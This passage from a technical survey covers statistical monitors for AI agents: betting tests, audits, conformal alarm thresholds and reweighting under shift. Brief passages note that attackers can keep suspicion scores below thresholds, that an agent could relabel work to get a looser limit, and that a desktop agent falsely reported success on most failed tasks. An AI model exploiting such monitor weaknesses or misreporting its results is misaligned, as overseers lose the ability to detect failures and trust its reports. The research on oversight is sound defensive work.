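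Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the distribution to drift but assume that the cases are independent. Bounds from learned bets require all the cases to have the same mean, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound on the running average that adapts to the variance of the losses. An agent's steps are not independent, but the derivation with Hoeffding's lemma shows how to drop that assumption by having the monitor track the average of each step's expected loss given the past.

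Podkopaev and Ramdas's test consistently detected the harmful increase in risk in a simulation where the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%. In another experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones, and an increase in risk of up to 10 percentage points was tolerated. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the risk beyond that limit, although to a person this is arguably the mildest of the distortions. With photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm. The test needs the true label of each case it counts, but the labels may arrive late.

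### Audits in which the auditor chooses the cases

An auditor who looks for weaknesses also creates adaptive data, because each result influences which case the auditor tries next. The cases are deliberately unrepresentative, so they can't show how well a system performs on average. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what they can show by testing two null hypotheses:

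- The model's null is that the system's average score is at least q in every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of its inputs. Rejecting it means that the system has a failure mode.
- The auditor's null is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy reaches a point after which every subgroup it selects has an average score below q. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

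The null hypothesis that the model's accuracy is at least q in every subgroup implies a next-step limit, because the next answer is then correct with probability at least q whichever subgroup the auditor picks. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that the accuracy in the chosen subgroup is 55%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.45/0.15 = 3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. If the subgroup's accuracy is in fact 55%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 12 answers.

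Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes for the model's null. The simplest uses a fixed guess at the accuracy in the failing subgroup, as in this example, and another estimates it from earlier answers. The other two divide the initial money among bets that start at different times, so that losses during the auditor's early search do not use up all of it.

Passing an audit means little if the auditor is weak. An auditor who tries only easy cases will see good scores and soon reject the auditor's null, even if the system fails badly elsewhere. The two null hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to settle on failing subgroups whenever any exist. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null can have more power than its permitted false alarm rate, because an auditor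 who is about to find a failure may have picked the same cases so far as one who never will.

One experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated the answers of a system that was weak in chemistry. With up to 250 labelled answers per audit, the most powerful e-process for an adaptive auditor combined learned guesses with staggered starting times. Auditors who sampled evenly across known subgroups, or followed a plan learned beforehand, often passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues report that some audits reach a conclusion from as few as 20 cases. In this experiment, an auditor who already knew where the system failed needed 15 to 25 cases.

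A second experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With q at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing at the start which they were. The same e-process again had the highest power of the four.

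The model's null is strict because it covers every set of inputs above the minimum size, including one chosen to include the system's mistakes. Suppose the system always gives the same answer to the same input, the required accuracy q is 85%, and the minimum size ε is 5% of inputs. Wrong answers on just over 0.75% of inputs would refute the null, because they make up more than 15% of some set that contains 5% of inputs. Almost any real system would fail, so the useful finding is which subgroup failed. The simulation avoided this problem by drawing each answer at random, with a probability that depended on the question's subject and level.

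Zhou and colleagues also assume that the score on one case does not depend on earlier cases, so an agent with memory would have to start afresh for each case.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

Engineers who design robots and other control systems sometimes prove safety with a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state of the system a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting score, so a robot that starts with a score of 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

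If a neural network learns the score from data, the condition on the score's average may fail in situations the training data did not cover. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this condition while the robot operates, in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their null hypothesis is that the expected score at the next step, given the past, is at most the current score. Because the hypothesis limits only the next step given the past, the robot's controller may respond to anything that has already happened.

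A change of δ in the score multiplies the wealth by 1 + λδ. The score cannot fall below zero, so the wealth stays nonnegative as long as λ is at most 1 divided by the current score. The monitor bases λ on recent changes, giving less weight to older ones, and does not bet when the weighted sum of those changes is negative.

Cao and colleagues also vary the alarm threshold over time. In a run of at most K steps, the monitor raises an alarm at step t if the wealth reaches a^(K−t)/α, where α is the permitted false alarm rate and a is a constant. With K = 400 and α = 5%, setting a to about 1.01 makes the threshold fall from about 1,080 at the first step to 20 at the last. This reduces early false alarms, but the monitor never reacts sooner than it would with a constant threshold of 20. Setting a to about 0.9975 lowers the threshold at the first step to 7.4 but raises the limit on the false alarm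 rate over the whole run to 13.6%. Cao and colleagues prove that a threshold schedule fixed in advance keeps the 5% limit for every wealth process only if the threshold never drops below 20.

With a valid certificate and a constant threshold, the highest false alarm rate from any of 1,000 starting states was 0.9%. With an invalid certificate for another system, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 79% of starting states. The alarm rate of a simpler monitor, which raised an alarm when the danger score had grown twentyfold, exceeded 5% from only 24% of starting states.

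Cao and colleagues then tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force, and locked the arm whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46%) without this stop and in 19 (11%) with it. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

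These results used a low early threshold and α = 10%, for which the proven limit on false alarms is about 27%. With a constant threshold, which keeps the 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 22% of runs. Many of the exits the monitor missed came within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the data, not that an accident will follow. The monitor raised alarms on 137 of the faulty runs, and at least 54 of those would have stayed inside the workspace without the stop. The test also relies on every unsafe state having a score of at least 1. A language agent would need a comparable score, such as a forecast of the chance that the run ends in harm. If the forecast is accurate given the record so far, it does not drift on average, so Cao and colleagues' test could check it.

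### Testing an agent on another agent's logs

Before letting a new version of an agent act, a company may want to know how often it would break a rule. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the old version's logs. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the method requires these probabilities for both versions.

Suppose the old agent uses the command line on 20% of steps and a file editor on 80%, while the new one would use the command line on 60% and the editor on 40%. If a command breaks a rule 20% of the time and an edit 5% of the time, the old agent's violation rate is 8% and the new agent's would be 14%.

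The evaluator sees only the old agent's steps and weights each one by the new agent's probability of taking that action divided by the old agent's. Commands get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and edits get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Each violation counts as its step's weight and each clean step counts as 0, so the average is 0.2 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 14%, which is the new agent's violation rate.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines such weights with betting. To test whether the new agent's rate is at most 10%, the gambler multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(wX − 0.1), where w is the weight and X is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Even a very large weight can't make the wealth negative, so the method needs no upper limit on the weights. The old agent may also keep learning, provided the log contains the probabilities it used at each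 step.

In this example, a gambler with the best fixed λ would typically need about 1,000 logged steps to reach a wealth of 20. If the new agent could run directly, a gambler making the best bet would need about 370. The logs provide weaker evidence because they rarely contain the commands that matter most. Waudby-Smith and colleagues reduce the variance by predicting each outcome from earlier data and weighting only the prediction error, up to a limit that keeps the bets safe.

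Before releasing a new agent, a company would usually test the opposite hypothesis, that the agent's violation rate is at least 10%, and release it only if the data provide enough evidence against that hypothesis. The same construction works with clean steps instead of violations.

The old agent must have some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. An agent that always picks its most probable action gives no information about the alternatives. The probabilities are also awkward to use with language models, because an action is a string of text, and two wordings of the same command count as different actions unless the evaluator groups them.

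A more serious difficulty is the action loop, in which an agent's action changes what it sees next. Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume that past actions do not affect later situations or outcomes. Without this assumption, the bounds still cover how the new agent would do at each step if it took over from the old one at that point, but not how it would do if it had acted from the beginning and reached different situations. Multiplying the weights along the whole run would address this, but ten commands in a row, each with a weight of 3, would have a combined weight of 59,049.

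The difference between a fixed rate and an average matters here too. In a simulation where a policy's performance changed abruptly at step 1,000, the betting bounds failed to contain the new average. Waudby-Smith and colleagues provide a separate confidence sequence that tracks the running average.

### Where the labels and the limit come from

All these tests need an outcome for every event they count, either a true label or a proxy there is reason to trust. If the proxy is a classifier's flags, the guarantee applies to flags, and its relevance to actual violations depends on how noisy the flags are and whether the agent can avoid them.

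Late labels delay an alarm, but the alarm can be invalid if reviewers are more likely to label some kinds of steps than others. Suppose 10% of an agent's steps are violations, and reviewers label every violation but only half of the clean steps. Violations then make up about 18% of the labelled steps, so an agent that meets a 10% limit appears to exceed it.

Random checks avoid this problem without requiring a label for every step. If reviewers check each step with a probability of 10%, the monitor can count each violation they find as 10 and every other step as 0. Given the past, the expected count at each step then equals the probability of a violation. *CELEUS* (2026) also relies on a signal with the correct conditional mean to evaluate language models when some test questions are more likely than others to be labeled. Random checks detect violations more slowly than full labeling because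 reviewers miss nine out of ten of them.

Sometimes an agent's work produces data that can be used to evaluate the agent. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) studies agents that change live software, where companies already use anytime-valid experiments to decide whether to keep a change. It uses tests of the individual changes to estimate what share of an agent's decisions were correct.

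The limit also needs a justification, and past data provide only part of it. Suppose reviewers take one random step from each of 1,000 good runs and find that the classifier flagged 80 of them. An upper confidence bound with a 2.5% chance of error is 9.9%, which supports a limit of 10% for the average good step. (The monitor would then have to wait for a wealth of 40 to keep the total chance of error at 5%.) But a next-step limit has to hold in every situation that a good agent might reach.

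For example, the 8% could come from a 35% chance of a flag on security steps, which make up a tenth of all steps, and a 5% chance on the rest. During a long security task, every bet against the 10% limit would favour the gambler, and a good agent would soon set off the alarm. Raising the limit to 35% everywhere would prevent these false alarms but would hide most misbehaviour on ordinary steps.

A better solution is to set a separate limit m for each kind of step and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(X − m). The proof of Ville's inequality still works if the monitor fixes m before it sees the outcome and the limit holds given everything known at that point. The monitor also has to classify the steps itself, because otherwise an agent could get the higher limit by describing ordinary work as security work.

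## Can past trajectories calibrate an alarm for the next one?

Past trajectories can calibrate an alarm for the next one as long as good trajectories keep coming from the same distribution. The monitor then needs no limit on the chance of a flag at each step, and the steps within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way. The condition applies to complete trajectories, and a new model version, tool or set of tasks can change their distribution.

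### One number for each trajectory

Suppose a monitor computes a suspicion score after each step, using everything the agent has done so far, and raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold. A trajectory triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score, or peak, exceeds the threshold. To limit the false alarm rate, we therefore only need to know the distribution of peaks among good trajectories.

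Suppose reviewers have judged 19 past trajectories to be good, and the highest of their peak scores is 0.74. If the next good trajectory is exchangeable with these 19, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that its peak is the highest of all 20. A threshold of 0.74 therefore limits the false alarm rate to 5%. This limit holds even if the trajectories differ in length or one suspicious step makes another more likely, because the calculation compares only complete trajectories. The monitor can still raise an alarm before a trajectory ends, since it checks each score against 0.74 on arrival.

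Unlike a betting monitor, this one needs no separate limit for security tasks, because the past good trajectories already include them in their usual proportion. But the guarantee is only marginal, meaning it limits the false alarm rate over all good trajectories together. If security tasks make up a tenth of good trajectories, half of them could set off the alarm while the overall false alarm rate stays at 5%. Long tasks are also more likely to set off false alarms, because each extra step is another chance for a high score.

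### Limits on average and limits with confidence

The 5% limit in this example is an average over calibration sets, so the false alarm rate of any particular threshold can be well above it. A team that plans to use one threshold for months may want more assurance about that threshold. Suppose it uses the highest peak among n independent good trajectories. The true false alarm rate exceeds α only if all n peaks fall in the lower 1 − α of the distribution, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^n. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires

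n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

When α and δ are both 5%, the result is 58.4, so the team needs 59 good trajectories. With 58, no threshold has the guarantee, so the monitor can't raise any alarms. A false alarm rate of 1% requires 299 good trajectories. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.8%, half of the alarms were right at a false alarm rate of 0.65%, which requires about 460 good trajectories.

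Both kinds of guarantee have a general version. Conformal risk control limits the average of any loss between 0 and 1 that can only rise, or only fall, as the threshold increases. For false alarms, the loss is 1 if a good trajectory sets off the alarm and 0 otherwise. If k of the n good calibration trajectories set off the alarm at some threshold, the method accepts that threshold when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the limit α. Adding 1 to k counts the next trajectory as a false alarm. With 100 good trajectories and a limit of 5%, up to four of them may set off the alarm.

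Learn-then-test keeps the false alarm rate at or below α with confidence 1 − δ. For each candidate threshold, it tests the null hypothesis that the false alarm rate is above α, starting with the highest threshold and working down. It stops at the first hypothesis it cannot reject and uses the last threshold that passed. The guarantee holds however many thresholds are tested, because the method can choose a threshold with too many false alarms only if it rejects the first true hypothesis it reaches, which has a probability of at most δ. With 100 good trajectories and both α and δ set to 5%, a threshold passes only if at most one of the trajectories sets off the alarm. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor for a desktop computer agent in this way.

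The limit with confidence also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that the trajectories must be independent. The cards in a shuffled deck, for example, are exchangeable but not independent. Once 51 have been dealt, the last one is certain, so there is no fixed error rate to estimate from the earlier cards.

### E-valuator

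Calibration on peaks limits false alarms for any score, even a useless one, so power depends on how quickly the score climbs when the agent is going wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) builds a score meant to do this from a verifier, a model that rates the agent's progress after each step. The score is the density ratio, which is the likelihood of the verifier's ratings so far in a failed trajectory divided by their likelihood in a successful one.

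If both of these densities were known, the ratio would be a test martingale for successful trajectories, and among all e-processes it would have the highest expected logarithm in failed ones. An alarm at 1/α would then limit false alarms to α without any calibration data. In practice nobody knows the densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier for each step to predict failure from the ratings so far. Bayes' rule turns the prediction into a ratio:

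density ratio = (chance of failure / chance of success, given the ratings) × (share of successes / share of failures in past runs).

Suppose 20% of past runs failed and the classifier now predicts a 50% chance of failure. The ratio is then 1 × 4 = 4. It reaches 20, the alarm level for α = 5%, when the predicted chance of failure is 83%. The length of a run also counts as evidence, because each step's classifier is trained only on runs that reached that step. If failed runs are twice as likely as successful ones to reach step 20, reaching it doubles the ratio.

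An estimated ratio is no longer a test martingale. Suppose a rating is either low or high, and 10% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones get a low rating. The true ratio is 5 for a low rating and 5/9 for a high one, so its average over successful runs is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1. If only 5% of the successful runs in a small sample get a low rating, the estimated ratio is 10 for a low rating and 0.53 for a high one. Its average over all successful runs is then 1.47, and because this is above 1, Ville's inequality no longer applies.

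Sadhuka and colleagues therefore replace the threshold 1/α with one chosen from the data. They train the classifiers on half of the calibration trajectories, compute the peak of the estimated ratio in each successful trajectory from the other half, and set the threshold using the ranked peaks. The limit on false alarms then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, however poor the estimates are, though poor estimates reduce the power. The theory of e-processes explains why the ratio is a good score, but the guarantee requires only that past and future successful trajectories are independent draws from one distribution.

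This guarantee also limits the average false alarm rate. The rate is at most α except with probability δ, so its average is at most α + δ. Sadhuka and colleagues assign a tenth of this total to δ. With the total set at 5%, their method requires 116 successful trajectories to set the threshold, compared with 19 for the simple ranking argument.

### What the E-valuator experiments found

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on six sets of mathematics and question-answering problems. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and the third is Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The ratings came from Claude Haiku 3.5 or from a model trained to grade solution steps. They used a fifth of each dataset for calibration and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows four monitors on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with a permitted false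 alarm rate of 0.4.

| Monitor | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rating, alarm below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio, randomized Ville threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw rating, calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The randomized threshold stays at 1/α until the last step, when it is multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, making an alarm at that step more likely. This method would stay within the false-alarm limit if the ratio were exact, but with the estimated ratio it slightly exceeded the limit here and also exceeded it on three of the other datasets.

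The two calibrated monitors have different false alarm rates, so their power is not directly comparable. If the monitor in the last row also raised alarms at random until its false alarm rate matched E-valuator's 0.31, its power would be about 0.50. E-valuator's power of 0.78 is well above that, so the ratio captures information in the sequence of ratings that the lowest rating alone does not. But a monitor that interrupts almost a third of good runs would be unacceptable for most purposes.

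Even a verifier with accurate probabilities can need a calibrated threshold, as an example from Sadhuka and colleagues shows. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 runs are rated 0.5% likely to succeed and 1,000 are rated 50%, and that exactly those shares succeed. The low group then has 495 successes and the high group has 500, so an alarm on every rating below 1% flags about half of all successful runs. The rating is the chance of success given the evidence, while the false alarm rate is the chance of seeing evidence that triggers an alarm given success, and the two can differ greatly depending on the base rate of success.

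E-valuator can also save computation by ending runs that are likely to fail. On the MATH dataset, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy (49% of problems solved instead of 57%) while using 84% of the tokens. That is a small gain, because skipping 16% of the problems at random would keep about 84% of the accuracy with the same number of tokens. The monitors that used only the verifier's ratings did worse than random skipping, needing more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy. On its best dataset, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

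These experiments used old models, Claude Haiku 3.5 from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, on tasks that were short compared with the hours of work that agents now do. The proof holds for any model, but statistical power varies with the model. The verifiers were also weak. They rated a successful trajectory better than a failed one only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

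With better ratings, using the density ratio may not justify the extra work. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, versions of E-valuator raised their alarms later than a single threshold. When a newer model graded the steps of mathematics solutions, the two methods had about the same power at the same level of confidence. On two sets of harmful text, E-valuator caught more cases in one and the single threshold caught more in the other. In the same experiments, E-valuator with the uncalibrated threshold of 1/α exceeded the false alarm limit at both 5% and 10% when the solutions came from a small Mistral model. The two studies' results may differ because a good grader's rating of a single step often reveals a failure, while a weak grader's ratings reveal it only as a pattern across many steps.

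### What counts as one case

Several methods from 2026 use the same mathematics but differ in what they count as one case. CURA and *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) both count a whole trajectory. *ToolChain-CRC* decides whether to accept the result of an agent that retrieves documents and calls tools. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) screens each tap or text entry before a phone agent carries it out. Gao audits monitors that read a language model's internal activations, and counts ten attempts at the same task as one case.

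| Work | One case | What the method limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues | Output sequence | False alarm rate, on average or with confidence | Simple threshold kept its limit on every dataset |
| Kumar and colleagues (CURA) | Trajectory | False alarm rate, with 95% confidence | Limit 10%: 6.6% false alarms, 42% of failures caught |
| Opoku and Banahene | Trajectory | Chance of accepting a failed run, on average | Limit 8%: 5.5% after a shift, with 86% of runs stopped |
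| Feng and colleagues | Single action | Chance of executing a harmful action, on average | Harm rate of 4.4% on harmful tasks |
| Gao | Ten attempts at one task | False alarm rate, with 95% confidence | Limit 10%: 18.7% to 20.0% false alarms |

Kumar and colleagues tested CURA on 361 desktop tasks. The agent failed 71 of them but declared success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were little help. CURA instead tracks outside signs of trouble, such as phrases like "not working", repeated screens and heavy token use. A running total rises when these signs are worse than in typical successful runs and falls otherwise, though never below zero. At the 10% limit, alarms came a median of 31 steps before the end of the run. About 61% of the alarms were correct, which reflects a base rate of failure of almost 20%.

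Much of this power comes from failed runs being long. A stricter test repeatedly split the successful runs into separate sets for fitting, calibration and measuring false alarms. In that test, CURA caught 41% of failures with a 10% limit on false alarms. An alarm based only on the number of tokens caught 34%, or about five fewer runs, although Kumar and colleagues checked its false alarms on the same successful runs that set its threshold. With a 5% limit, the token alarm caught slightly more than CURA. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% in the browser and none in the media player or on document tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and without obvious signs of trouble.

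Kumar and colleagues then reran 70 of the failed tasks and let a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, step in whenever the alarm sounded. It stepped in on 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. They estimate that chance differences between runs could account for about 13 of these successes.

Opoku and Banahene limit a different error, the probability that a run fails and the monitor accepts it anyway. This probability is calculated over all runs, including those the monitor stops, so many of the accepted runs can still be failures. In their hardest test, the monitor accepted only 13.6% of runs, and 5.5% of all runs were accepted despite having failed. The result met the 8% limit, but about 40% of the accepted runs had failed. The test used scripted agents that searched public text and called a counting tool, rather than a language model.

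The paper's risk score for a trajectory is one minus the product of (1 − step score) over all steps. Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give about 0.5. Small risks accumulate over a long run, so 50 steps with scores of only 0.02 give 0.64. Calibration keeps the error limit valid in both cases, but a monitor using this score would tend to stop long runs whether or not they were going wrong.

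CORA's smaller unit lets it block one bad action and leave the rest of the run alone. But errors add up over a run, so a 1% limit per proposed action permits an average of one harmful action in a run of 100 actions. Actions within a run are also correlated, so 1,000 calibration actions from 20 runs carry less information than 1,000 from separate runs. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping blocks of each trajectory together when they split the data.

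On 150 harmful phone tasks, CORA had a harm rate of 4.4%, slightly higher than the 3.6% of AutoGLM, a phone agent with no added protection. But CORA chose the right response, such as refusing or asking the user to confirm, on 80% of those tasks, compared with 44% for AutoGLM. Its unnecessary intervention rate was 0.4% on harmless tasks and 19% on harmful ones.

Even a single action may be too coarse a unit. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the separate arguments of a tool call, such as the recipient and the body of an email. In its data, about 12% of arguments named a target, such as a recipient or an account. A 1% limit on the average violation rate across all arguments could therefore allow a rate of about 8% among targets. On one benchmark, a method with a 10% limit on the average had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every target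 that an attacker had changed. A separate threshold for each kind of argument solves this, provided there is enough data. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, which is too few, since even a 1% limit that holds only on average requires 99 examples.

Gao's audit calibrates the alarm on whole tasks instead of single attempts, because a 5% false alarm rate on each attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts. It uses the highest score over all the safe attempts at a task, just as E-valuator uses the highest ratio over all the steps in a run. One monitor ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at the per-task threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt. For another set of tasks, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases. A 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so the monitor never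 raised an alarm.

### When good trajectories change

All of these guarantees assume that the next good trajectory comes from the same distribution as the calibration set. Gao found that new tasks alone can break this assumption. The agent, monitor and threshold stayed fixed, but the calibration and test sets used different tasks from the same test environment. A threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% led to false alarms in 14 of 75 cases. If the two sets had come from one distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

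Model updates cause a similar problem. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the desktop agent's planning model with a stronger one, CURA's false alarm rate tripled. Its risk score still separated failures from successes to some extent, but the scores of successful runs had shifted, so the old threshold was no longer right.

New tools and data sources can push the error rate far past its limit. In Opoku and Banahene's hardest test, where retrieval got worse and more tasks needed a tool, a fixed trajectory threshold with an 8% limit accepted failed runs 22.9% of the time. Their full method stayed within the limit by giving more weight to similar past runs and stopping far more new runs.

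*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Li calibrated language models that classify network traffic, then applied them to another dataset. Their prediction sets never contained the true label, even where the model's best guess was right 78% of the time. The models were less confident on the new data, so almost no label passed the old threshold and nearly all the sets were empty. So many empty sets are at least easy to notice without labels. The monitor's equivalent would be a sudden jump in alarms.

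None of these experiments tested agents that keep notes between runs. Such notes would undermine calibration by changing what good runs look like. If an agent remembers which commands work, its later runs may be shorter and have fewer chances to set off an alarm. If it uses its experience to attempt longer tasks, its runs will be longer and have more chances. When each step has the same small chance of a false alarm, doubling the length of good runs raises a per-run false alarm rate of 5% to almost 10%.

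Memory also makes trajectories depend on each other, while the formula that gives 59 assumes they are independent. If all 59 calibration runs follow one remembered recipe, their peaks may be almost identical, and the team can learn little from them about a run that departs from the recipe. The team can avoid this by clearing the memory before each run, but it then calibrates the alarm on a different agent from the one it deploys.

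Users can have the same effect even if the agent doesn't change. As they learn what it can do, they may give it harder and less familiar work, which makes good trajectories look more suspicious. Attackers who learn to keep their scores below the threshold reduce the monitor's power without affecting its false alarm rate.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate after each change, which requires at least 59 new good trajectories for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. A company with thousands of runs a day can collect these quickly, although separate thresholds for 12 kinds of task would require more than 700. Each recalibration also has a 5% chance of setting the threshold too low to meet the limit. Over 12 independent monthly updates, the chance of this happening at least once can be as high as 46%. Gao notes that the guarantee covers a single threshold, not a series of redeployments that respond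 to earlier results.

Someone also has to decide which of the new trajectories are good, and the agent's own judgment is a poor guide. In the CURA experiments, 64 of the 331 runs that the agent declared successful were failures. Treating these failures as good would add their high scores to the calibration set and raise the threshold. The monitor would then miss more failures, though it would not raise more false alarms. Leaving out good runs because they look suspicious lowers the threshold and pushes the false alarm rate above its limit. This is a particular danger when alarms stop runs before anyone can see how they would have ended.

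## Can reweighting old data correct for a shift that the agent causes?

Reweighting can correct for a shift that an agent causes if we know how likely the agent was to choose each input, and if a given input leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities whenever the agent chooses it. Weighted conformal prediction does this by weighting each calibration point in proportion to how likely it would be under the new distribution. If the agent moves far from its past behaviour, the guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets can become too wide to be useful.

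### Which value is the newest?

Suppose an agent's run has two steps. The agent starts with a test 80% of the time and with a deployment 20% of the time. After a test, it deploys 50% of the time, and after a deployment, it tests 10% of the time. A reviewer learns that a run contained one test and one deployment, but not which came first. Across all runs, the probability of a test followed by a deployment is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the probability of a deployment followed by a test is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Given what the reviewer knows, the probability that the deployment came second is therefore 0.40/0.42, or about 95%.

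Weighted conformal prediction applies this reasoning to n calibration points and one new point. Given all n + 1 values without their order, the weight of each value is the probability that it is the newest:

weight of value i = (total likelihood of the orderings that put value i last) / (total likelihood of all orderings).

The newest score is then a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with these weights as the probabilities. For a 90% prediction set, the threshold is the lowest score for which the scores at or below it carry at least 90% of the weight, so the newest score has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This is true for every collection of values, so it is also true on average. The new outcome is still unknown when we set the threshold, so the method treats the new score as infinite, which can only raise the threshold.

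If the data are exchangeable, every value is equally likely to be the newest, so each has a weight of 1/(n + 1). The method then reduces to the ordinary ranking of scores.

### Covariate shift

In covariate shift, the inputs come from a new distribution, but the relation of outcome to input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) derives the weights for this case. Suppose the n old inputs are drawn independently from a density p and the new input is drawn from a density q. The likelihood of an ordering that puts value i last is q(xᵢ), times p(xⱼ) for every other input xⱼ, times the probability of each outcome given its input. The outcome probabilities and the product of all n + 1 values of p are the same in every ordering, so dividing by both leaves the density ratio w(xᵢ) = q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ). The weight of value i is w(xᵢ) divided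 by the sum of all n + 1 ratios.

For example, suppose a model predicts how many minutes a run will take, and its errors on nine past runs were 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 minutes. The six smallest errors came from documentation tasks and the three largest from security tasks. Security tasks were a third of the work in the past but will now be 60%. The density ratio is 0.6/(1/3) = 1.8 for security tasks and 0.4/(2/3) = 0.6 for documentation tasks. Only their relative size matters, so we can use a weight of 3 for security tasks and 1 for documentation tasks.

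If the next run is a security task, its weight is also 3 and the total weight is 6 + 9 + 3 = 18. Scores up to 8 carry 12/18 of the weight (67%), and those up to 9 carry 15/18 (83%). The 80% threshold is therefore 9, and no finite threshold reaches 90%.

| Next run | 80% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any task, equal weights | 8 | 9 |
| Documentation task, reweighted | 9 | 9 |
| Security task, reweighted | 9 | Infinite |

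A prediction set becomes infinite whenever the new point's own weight exceeds the permitted error. Here the weight is 17% and the permitted error is 10%. The same weights give a p-value, which is the combined weight of the new score and every calibration score at least as large. For a security task the p-value is never below 17%, so a monitor that needed a p-value of 10% or less to raise an alarm could never flag such a task.

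Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to shift two of the five inputs and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true outcome, averaged 82.2% with equal weights and 90.8% with the correct weights, against a target of 90%.

However, coverage varied more between repetitions than it did without a shift, because unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the nine runs in the example have an effective sample size of 15²/33, or about 7.

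### When the data determine the next input

Ordinary covariate shift assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. An agent that learns from its data breaks this assumption. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift and studies it in protein engineering, where an engineer trains a model on proteins whose brightness has been measured, then uses the model to propose a better one. The proposal depends on the earlier measurements, but the brightness of any given protein does not depend on how it was chosen.

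To weight an old protein, we now have to calculate how likely it would be to be the newest if the engineer had trained the model on all the other proteins, including the one that is really the newest. That model would have made different proposals, so the numerator of each density ratio comes from a different model. Because the newest protein's brightness is unknown, we also have to repeat the calculation for every value it might have. For some simple models, such as ridge regression, the predictions change linearly with the unknown value, and n + 1 fitted models are enough.

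An engineer with plenty of data can avoid this by training the model on one part and calibrating on the rest. Once the model is fixed, its proposals don't depend on the calibration data, so ordinary covariate shift weights apply.

Fannjiang and colleagues used a dataset of all 8,192 combinations of the 13 differences between two fluorescent proteins. The simulated engineer chose a protein with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). At λ = 0 all proteins are equally likely to be chosen, while at λ = 6 a protein with predicted brightness one unit higher is about 400 times as likely. With a target of 90%, coverage on the blue-light measurements never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But when λ was high and training data were scarce, many intervals contained the dataset's entire range of brightness.

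Ordinary covariate shift weights, which have no guarantee here, often gave wider intervals than the correct weights. The two methods gave more similar results when a single data point had less influence on the model.

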